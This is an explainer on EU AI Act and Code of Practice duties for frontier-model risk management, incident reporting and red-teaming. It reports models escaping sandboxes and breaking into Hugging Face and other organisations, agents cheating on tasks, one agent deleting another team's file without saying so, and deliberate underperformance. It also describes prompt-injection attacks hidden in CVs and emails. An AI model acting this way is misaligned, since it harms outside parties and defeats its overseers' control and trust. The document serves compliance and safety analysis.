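Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The framework must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to fundamental rights.

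For each of the four risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, a signatory might set its first cyber tier at finding simple flaws in software and its second at breaking into a well-defended network without help. In its Framework, the signatory describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

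The provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. As with high-risk systems, the provider sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, but it must justify that threshold and include a safety margin for errors in its tests. It must also give the AI Office the full Framework within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can therefore compare the thresholds of competing providers, which is harder for an authority supervising thousands of hiring tools.

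The signatory must review the Framework at least every 12 months after release, or earlier if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident or a near miss.

Under the Code's cybersecurity commitment, safeguards must at least withstand insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced attackers with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders can include the models themselves, which providers must run in isolated environments (sandboxes) to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. The commitment ends when the provider publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) or securely deletes them.

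### When must a provider test a released model again?

The Code combines two kinds of testing. One is **lighter evaluations**, such as automated tests, which the company runs throughout a model's life at trigger points it sets in its Framework. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation, a new group of users or a new tool. For example, the company might run a short set of tests every month and whenever it lets the model use another program.

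The **full assessment** is done before release and whenever the company must update its Model Report, the document that explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. Its tests must meet much stricter standards. The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least as much skill as the attackers the company is worried about. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days of testing an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods.

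The Code lists red-teaming only as one example of an evaluation method, but signatories must still do adversarial testing because Article 55 requires it. The Code also requires signatories to adversarially test any safeguards they rely on to call a model safe.

A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Examples include:

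- The model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, perhaps through further training.
- The model gets access to new tools, or customers start using it in a very different way.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- Researchers develop much better tests, or show that the old ones were misleading.

If the company changes the model on purpose, it has to finish the new assessment and the update before it releases the change. Suppose a company releases a chatbot model in March and wants to let it send emails and make payments from June. If that is a material change, the company must finish both before June.

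The Code is stricter about planned changes than the rule for high-risk systems, where a provider can avoid a new conformity assessment by planning a change in advance. Under the Code, a planned change can still require a full assessment, although the provider does not have to repeat the parts that remain valid.

The company's most capable models also need an updated report every six months. This does not apply if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model the company has already assessed. The last exception requires that the model score no higher than the assessed model on short, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no new risk scenario or known feature that would materially increase the risk. This avoids much duplicate work, but a less capable model can be more likely to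 act outside its limits, and a short benchmark may not reveal this.

### How do providers and outside evaluators monitor a released model?

Post-market monitoring under the Code has a narrower purpose than monitoring under Article 72. The company has to gather information that could show that a systemic risk has become unacceptable or that the Model Report is out of date. It does not have to check whether every hiring tool built on the model treats men and women equally, though widespread discrimination could become a systemic risk.

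The Code lets the company choose its monitoring methods. Its examples include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and searches of public forums and software repositories. They also include monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, when outsiders cannot see it. A company that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

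The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

1. the most capable version on the market,
2. that version's chain of thought, if it has one, and
3. the version with the fewest safeguards.

The third version shows what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or take legal action against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

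These protections are valuable because an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish bad results. But the company still selects the evaluators under its own published criteria. The Code also does not define an "adequate" number of evaluators, so a company could probably comply with just a few. Outside evaluators must also take part in the full assessment, unless the model is similarly safe or the company looked early and found nobody qualified.

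### Who inside the company does the monitoring?

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published in October, concentrates on this division because it sees the greatest need for clarification there. It compares the rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. The Code itself describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

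| Responsibility | Who has it | What that person or body does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent body | Supervises the company's risk management |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Carries out risk assessments and checks the process |
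| Assurance | Usually the head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Tells the board whether the process works |

In the chief risk officer's "support and monitoring" role, monitoring means checking how the company manages risk, not watching the model day to day. Operational managers under the head of research or products can do that daily work, so the executive who wants to release the next model may also lead the response to an incident. The chief risk officer is meant to counterbalance that executive, but the Code does not expressly give the officer a veto over releases. A company can choose a different structure if it assigns all four responsibilities suitably.

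### When must a provider report a serious incident?

The Code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | Latest first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
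| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

As under Article 73, a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger a report, and the first report can be incomplete as long as the company points out the gaps. The report covers the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow.

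While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved. For example, if a company learns on 3 May that its model was involved in a cyberattack, the first report is due by 8 May. If it sends the report that day, an update is due by 5 June. If it resolves the incident on 20 June, the final report is due by 19 August. The Code sets no deadline for resolving the incident, so it could be a long time before the final report is due.

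Two companies may have to report the same failure. If a new language model makes the CV-screening tool reject older applicants, the vendor may have to report it under Article 73 once the high-risk duties begin, and the model's provider may have to report it under Article 55. The model's provider may not know what happens inside the vendor's tool, so the Code requires it to tell the companies that build on its model about any direct reporting channels.

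The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are clearer than the threshold for reporting them. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says the Code leaves questions about the reporting criteria unanswered. For instance, the Code does not explain how bad a cybersecurity breach must be to count as serious.

### What happened in 2026?

The earliest incident seems to have been the least harmful. In the spring, agents built on OpenAI's models took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. The public learned of this only later. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company commented publicly.

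In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and then compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch describe. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

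On 31 July, senior Commission officials responded to both cases by calling on developers to have tools that monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models have systemic risk also received questions on Article 55.

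On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident and let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. According to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), OpenAI's report describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour in models with reduced safeguards, including cheating on tasks, excessive persistence and unauthorised communication. Huxiu also cites safety experts as saying that staff had noticed unusual communication in May but let training continue. If that is correct, about two months before the break-in OpenAI had the kind of warning that lighter evaluations are meant to act on.

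Two more cases became public in September. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki, but did not disclose when or under which provision. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* then reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

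The problem also arose outside the EU and at other companies. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI waited a month to inform the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public.

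Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information. On the same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. She had said earlier that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It is not entirely clear whether the requests Euronews described were new or part of those sent in August.

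The questions had become more specific by November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Code gives a less readable chain of thought as an example of what a Model Report might have to mention, so the Commission can compare the companies' answers with what they had reported.

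By early December there was no sign of a decision. A request for information is an early step and does not mean the AI Office has found a breach.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear, because the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

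The definition in Article 3(49) requires one of four kinds of harm. Applied to the Hugging Face incident, they give a weak case for a duty to report:

- **Death or serious harm to health.** Nobody has reported any.
- **Critical infrastructure.** Even if a platform for AI models counted, the disruption would have to be irreversible.
- **Breach of fundamental-rights law.** If the agents had collected personal data from Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI might have processed the data without a legal basis under the GDPR. But according to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data.
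- **Serious harm to property.** Repairing a compromised system costs money, but the Act does not explain whether software and data count as property.

The case is much stronger under the Code, which expressly includes cyberattacks among the breaches that companies must report within five days. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

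As a signatory, OpenAI probably had to report the incident if it wanted to rely on the Code to show compliance. OpenAI could object that the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines "serious incident". On that reading, a cyberattack would have to be reported only if it also caused one of the four harms. But then the five-day deadline would rarely matter, because many serious breaches cause none of them. The Code also calls for an interpretation that serves its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a model that breaks out of a test and into another company is close to the central example of such a risk.

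A company that has not signed the Code could point to the narrower definition in the Act. If one of its models caused an identical incident, it would have a better argument than a signatory that it had no duty to report it.

The wiki report is harder to explain as a legal duty, since nobody seems to have broken into anything or suffered serious harm. Hennis suggests that OpenAI may have reported it anyway because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and because a narrow reading of the duty to report would have fitted badly with the company's promise to disclose more. That is plausible, but if so, the AI Office learned of the case partly because OpenAI chose to report it. OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, which shows the weakness of relying on companies to make that choice.

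Companies have even more discretion over near misses. Hennis counts three measures in the Code that require companies to consider near misses when reviewing the Framework, identifying risks and updating the Model Report. A fourth requires companies to include related patterns, such as data on near misses, in their reports on serious incidents. None of the four requires a separate report when a near miss happens.

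### Does the duty cover a model before release?

According to Constantin, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes testing from the Act entirely. Article 2(8), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a company becomes a model's provider only when it places the model on the market. Huxiu sees a structural gap here because the OpenAI models that escaped were still in internal testing and not intended for release.

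There are three main arguments against such a broad exemption:

1. **Real-world testing.** Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the models did reach real computers. But the Act uses this term for planned tests of a system outside the laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit well.
2. **The wording on development.** Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, and recital 115 refers to serious incidents caused by its "development or use". This shows that lawmakers were thinking about more than finished products. However, both still assume that the company is a provider.
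3. **Versions of the same model.** If the escaped model was a new version of one already on the market, the company already has duties for that model. The Code treats versions with different training, tools or safeguards as the same model, and the Commission's guidelines include later development of a model in its life cycle.

The third argument seems the strongest because it does not require a court to stretch the exemption. It also explains why the result could vary between incidents. The result may depend on whether the company was testing an improved version of a released model or something entirely new, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

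| Situation | Duty to report under the Act | What the Code adds for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A released model attacks another company's systems | Yes, if the harm fits the Act's definition | A five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| A new version of a released model escapes from a test | Probably, on the same condition | The same deadline, because the Code covers development after release |
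| An entirely new model escapes before release | Probably not | A commitment to manage risks during development, but it is doubtful whether the AI Office could enforce it |
| A company uses a model only internally and never releases it | Usually not | The Framework should consider it, with the same doubt about enforcement |

Other laws still apply in the last two situations, since Article 2(8) requires research and testing to comply with EU law. If an escaped model obtains personal data, the organisation it attacked may have to report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR, so that authority could hear about the incident before the AI Office does. But the organisation may not know that an AI model was responsible, and cannot explain how the model escaped.

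### What about models a company keeps for itself?

A company may use a powerful model for months before selling it, for instance to write software or help develop the next model. Such a model can escape or sabotage work even if it is never sold. It may also have fewer safeguards than the public version.

The Act only partly covers a company's internal use of its own models. For AI systems, "putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU, but the rules for models depend on placing them on the market. Recital 97 narrows this gap by treating a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

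Article 55 arguably covers some internal use, because a model that writes most of the code for a company's public chatbot could count as essential for that product. But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain, and the rule on own use applies to use in the EU. A US company that uses an unreleased model only in California is probably outside the Act, even if the model later attacks a computer in Berlin.

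The Code's wording goes further. Its Framework must take account of the models a signatory is developing or using, and "use" includes the signatory's own use. But the Code also defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the Act's definition takes precedence. A signatory could therefore argue that an unreleased research model is not a "model" in the Code's sense. That would make the references to development before release nearly pointless, so it is probably not the intended reading. Still, a voluntary code cannot extend the AI Office's powers beyond the Act.

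Some US states regulate more of the process before release. Huxiu notes that California counts computation used for retraining and that Illinois includes development in its law, with assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits as indirect controls. California also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but officials there found that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold.

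GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules specifying the data that companies must preserve, and some legal protection for companies that report early. The Hugging Face incident supports the call for independent investigations, because OpenAI's voluntary investigation was limited in scope and left important questions open.

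The EU could adopt some of these ideas, such as a duty for signatories to report near misses with released models, by revising the Code. Parliament and Council would probably have to amend Article 2(8) to cover entirely new models before release. A narrow amendment could leave ordinary research exempt and require a report only when a model gains unauthorised access to systems outside the company. The duty would then no longer depend on whether the company had planned to sell the model.

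## Which duties can red-teaming and repeated evaluation fulfil?

The law explicitly requires only providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. But the vendor of the CV-screening tool can use the same methods to show that its tool is accurate and resists attacks, and the employer can use the results to show that it protects applicants' data. How much a test proves depends on how the testers chose the cases, how many they ran and what they counted as a failure.

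### How do teams test a system that is already in use?

Technical teams usually combine several methods:

- **Manual red-teaming.** Testers adapt their attacks to the system's answers. If the tool ignores white text on a CV, a tester might hide the instruction in the file's metadata instead. The team learns which failures skilled people can cause, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.
- **Automated red-teaming.** A program, often another language model, writes and refines large numbers of attacks. This makes it cheap to repeat the exercise for every version.
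- **Regression tests.** The team runs a fixed set of cases on each new version and looks for answers that have become worse.
- **Scheduled benchmark runs.** The team runs a standard test every month or quarter, so that it can compare the system with its own earlier results or with other products.
- **Sampling live traffic.** The team draws a random sample of real requests, and a person or a classifier labels the answers. This measures how often a known problem occurs in actual use.
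- **Replaying real conversations.** The team gives a new version the beginning of old conversations and lets it write the next answer. This estimates how often problems will occur before any user sees the new version.

Totals can be misleading in regression tests. Suppose the old and new versions each misjudge 20 of the same 500 CVs. If the old version judged 15 of the new version's 20 correctly, the vendor has 15 new failures to explain, although the error rate is the same.

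A new version of a model can also behave worse than older ones. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared it with two older OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the new model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than either of them. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers a different set of tests, warns that results without safeguards do not reflect performance in public deployment. A vendor therefore has to test its complete product as well as the model inside it.

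Sampling live traffic works only if the labels are reliable. Suppose the vendor's 50 customers together process 100,000 applications a month, and the tool follows a hidden instruction in 100 of them. A classifier that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other applications will flag 1,089, of which only 90 are real. Before the vendor uses the number of flagged applications, someone has to check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged ones.

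Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried the replay method on ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and used a language model to grade answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they graded real traffic the same way and compared the results with the predictions.

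For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. On the part of the list where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, replaying was right in 92% of cases, against 54% for the prompts. It predicted exact frequencies less reliably, and one prediction was 21 times too low.

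Replaying is harder for AI agents, because an unreleased version might send a real email or delete a real file. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the agent's tools. When this model had the original conversation, the matching version of the code and read-only access to some services, its imitation was hard to tell from a real run. A second model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

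### What does an attack success rate measure?

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. The rate means little without definitions of what counts as an attack and what counts as a success.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the AI will read, such as an email, a web page or a CV. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attack had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

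The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is therefore 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

An earlier competition used another denominator, user sessions, in which a participant can send several messages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports an average success rate of 12.7% per session, but its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to about 3.4% per attempt. Someone who compared 12.7% in 2025 with 3.2% in 2026 might conclude that agents had become four times safer, when most of the difference comes from the choice of denominator.

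Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Attackers who learn from their failures may do better. A job applicant normally has one attempt per vacancy, but could practise by applying to other employers that use the same tool.

### What have the large studies found?

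The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. It includes the results of a November competition and a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios | Over 62,000 successes; every model failed on every target behaviour |
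| Dziemian and colleagues, published in March 2026 | 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios | Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan's competition, November 2026 | 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts | 2.8% of attempts succeeded; between 0.3% and 11.4%, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, December 2026 | 20 models worked on tasks in 25 scenarios, without an attacker | Agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model |

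For the CV-screening tool, the most useful result is the 2025 study's finding that indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is using an indirect attack, so a vendor that tests only what recruiters type would miss the more dangerous kind of attack. Zou and colleagues also found little connection between a model's resistance to attacks and its size or general ability, so the vendor cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer.

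*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario from the cheating benchmark in which an agent was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. Nobody had tricked the agent, so a company that only red-teamed its agents might never see this kind of failure.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller gaps can be. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, so a difference between 4% and 6% is not a good reason for a buyer to choose one model over another.

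Gray Swan was involved in all four studies and also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. UK and US government institutes helped judge the 2025 competition, which makes those results more credible. Still, similar evidence from more than one company would be better.

Competition results also do not show how often attacks succeed in real life. Participants in the 2026 study could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who sends several messages might succeed more often.

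Attacks also become outdated as models change. Gray Swan held the prompt-injection competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A vendor that still uses its 2026 list of attacks in 2029 will mostly test whether its supplier has fixed old problems.

### What can 1,000 tests without a failure prove?

If the vendor runs 1,000 independent tests and the tool passes them all, the vendor can put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A tool with a true failure rate of p would pass every test with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3% and lower when p is higher. This still allows up to about 300 failures a month for a vendor whose customers receive 100,000 applications a month.

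A quick way to calculate the limit is to divide three by the number of tests:

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures still possible in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The tests have to be independent. If the vendor runs 100 CVs ten times each, it does not have 1,000 independent tests, because a CV that passes once will probably pass again. The tests must also resemble actual use. If all the test CVs are in English, the vendor learns very little about French ones.

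For deliberate attacks, this second condition is almost impossible to meet, because attackers look for a method that works rather than choosing one at random. In Gray Swan's November competition, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded, so 1,000 failed attempts by beginners would not show that an expert would fail too. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if red-teamers find nothing, the vendor knows only that they found no weakness with the time, skill and access they had.

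The same mathematics can turn the "probabilistic thresholds" that Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires into a clear rule. The vendor might decide in advance to test the tool on 1,000 CVs from a defined collection of attacks, and to pass it only if the results show with 95% confidence that it follows hidden instructions in fewer than 0.5% of such CVs. The tool then passes if it fails on at most one CV. Two failures are too many, because a tool with a true failure rate of exactly 0.5% would fail two times or fewer about 12% of the time, and 95% confidence allows only 5%.

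The vendor also has to decide how many times it may repeat the test. A tool with a true rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of passing a single test. But if the vendor draws 20 new samples and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 56%. The vendor should therefore report every run.

### Which tests count towards which duty?

No test fulfils a duty on its own, because each duty also requires someone to act on the results. The table shows the duties for which red-teaming and repeated evaluation provide the most useful evidence.

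| Duty | Useful tests | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 9(8): testing before release | Evaluations and red-teaming against thresholds set in advance | Whether the threshold itself is acceptable |
| AI Act, 15(5): resistance to attack | Red-teaming of the complete system, repeated after repairs | Weaknesses that are hard to find from outside, such as manipulated training data |
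| AI Act, 55: evaluation and adversarial testing of the most capable models | Manual and automated red-teaming, with and without safeguards | Protection of the model against theft, and incident reporting |
| AI Act, 72: post-market monitoring | Sampling of live traffic | Problems that nobody has told the classifier to look for |
| GDPR, 32(1)(d): regular testing of security measures | Attempts to extract or change personal data | Unfair results that involve no security problem |

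A team can use one exercise to help meet several duties. If a red-teamer gets the CV-screening tool to reveal another applicant's CV, the finding is relevant to Articles 9 and 15(5) of the AI Act and to Article 32 of the GDPR. The vendor still needs a separate conclusion for each duty, because the AI Act's duties concern the whole system, while Article 32 concerns only the security of personal data.

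Red-teaming also matters for image generators because of the new ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system from which users can foreseeably and reproducibly obtain such material without significant technical changes, if it lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" this. A provider can hardly know whether its safeguards are reliable unless somebody has tried to get around them. Testers need legal advice first, because producing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even in a test.

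### What does Article 15(5) require?

Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

- **Data poisoning** manipulates the training data, for example by adding fake CVs with false labels.
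- **Model poisoning** manipulates a ready-made component that the provider uses in training.
- **Adversarial examples** are inputs designed to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks** try to extract secret information from the model.

A CV with a hidden instruction fits the description of an adversarial example in Article 15(5), although the article does not mention prompt injection. The applicant probably still counts as "unauthorised" even though the employer invited the application, because the employer gave permission to submit a CV, not to control the ranking. A recruiter who manipulates the tool to favour a friend is harder to describe as a third party, so the vendor should treat that case as foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

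The article also does not require the system to resist every attack, but the measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. This is the only workable reading, because competitors broke every model in the 2025 and early 2026 studies, and requiring perfect resistance would keep all such models out of high-risk systems. But the vendor cannot use those studies to justify any attack success rate, however high. The vendor can remove hidden text before the model reads the CV, warn the recruiter, and prevent the tool from sending emails without approval. It should then repeat the attacks to find out how much these measures helped.

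Suppose 1% of 100,000 monthly applicants hide an instruction in their CV. If 8.5% of these attempts succeed, 85 applicants will manipulate their ranking each month. If the vendor reduces the success rate to 0.5%, the number falls to five. The Act does not specify how low the number must be, but the vendor can explain five successful manipulations much more easily than 85.

### Who has to prove that security was adequate?

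Article 32(1)(d) of the GDPR requires the measures that protect personal data to include, as appropriate, a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating" whether those measures work. This duty also covers old tools that may be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The leading ruling is the Court of Justice's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a commentary in a data protection journal, describes it as the first judgment specifically on these requirements. In July 2019, the media revealed that attackers had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's tax agency and that personal data from it were online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued for about €510 because she feared criminals might misuse her data.

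The lower court had rejected the claim, partly because the claimant had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. The Court of Justice held that, in a claim for damages, the controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. Otherwise, people would have to prove failures inside a computer system they cannot see, and their right to compensation would lose much of its effect.

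The ruling also protects controllers, because a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires controllers to reduce risks, not eliminate them. But a controller cannot escape liability merely because criminals carried out the attack. The Court's press release *Cybercrime* (2023) emphasises that fear of misuse can itself count as damage, which makes the financial risk considerable. If six million people each received €510, the total would exceed €3 billion, although each claimant must prove actual damage.

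National courts have to examine which measures the controller took, how it applied them and what practical effect they had, so a written security policy is not enough. Red-teaming results are useful because they measure the practical effect. An employer could show, for example, that testers extracted other applicants' data in 12 of 400 attempts in March, that the vendor then changed the access controls, and that the same 400 attempts all failed in April.

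Courts need not always order a report from an outside expert, and such a report does not automatically settle the matter. According to the judgment, a recent review by an independent authority, for example, can make one unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a red-teaming report from 2026 would be too old to carry much weight after an attack in 2029, especially if the vendor had replaced the model twice.

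The employer is the controller, but the vendor usually has the test results. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to give the controller the information needed to show compliance with that article, including the processor's security duties, and to allow audits. The employer should ask for the results while the contract is running, because it may be hard to get them from a vendor that fears being sued itself.

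The ruling gives companies a good reason to test their security, whereas they have some reason to avoid measuring bias. The controller has the burden of proof, and if it never tested its security, it will have little to show a court. Test results can be evidence against a company if it finds a serious weakness and does nothing.

### What turns a test into usable evidence?

A bare statement that red-teaming found no critical problems is of little use as evidence, because an authority would not know which version of the tool the testers attacked, how hard they tried or what they considered critical. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to describe the test procedures, data and metrics, and to include test logs and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

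A useful report contains at least the following:

- **The system.** The exact version of the tool and the model, the settings, and which safeguards were on.
- **The rule.** The threshold, the number of tests and the definition of a failure, with proof that the team wrote them down before testing.
- **The cases.** Where the test material came from, and how it differs from actual use.
- **The testers.** Their skill, their time, what they could see, and whether they depend on the company.
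- **The results.** All runs, including unclear and failed ones, and the method of judging them.
- **The response.** Who decided what to do, what changed, and the result of the repeated test.

The vendor should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the test results. If a hidden instruction moves an applicant from rank 900 to rank 600, the tool has followed the instruction, but the applicant still does not reach the top 100. The vendor could reasonably count every case in which the tool follows the instruction or only those that change the shortlist, but if it chooses after seeing the results, it can pick whichever number is smaller.

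For the most capable general-purpose models, Annex XI requires similar documentation of evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, of internal or external adversarial testing. These reports can help attackers because they describe how to break the system. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software but withheld most of the successful attacks. They shared those with government institutes and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. A vendor can likewise give customers the attack success rates and the fixes, and share the exact attacks only with authorities and auditors.

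### May a company use real conversations as test material?

Real conversations make tests more realistic. In the OpenAI study, predictions from recent user data were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for predictions from WildChat, a public collection of older conversations whose users had agreed to publication. But conversations and CVs usually contain personal data, even with the names removed, so the GDPR limits their reuse.

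The company needs a legal basis for the testing, and the testing must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. The Court of Justice considered a similar case in *Digi* (C-77/21, October 2022). A Hungarian internet provider had copied customer data into a test database to deal with a technical fault, and kept the copy for nearly 18 months, until an ethical hacker gained access to it. The Court ruled that a company may use customer data for tests and error correction if this is compatible with the original purpose, but must not keep the test database longer than the tests require.

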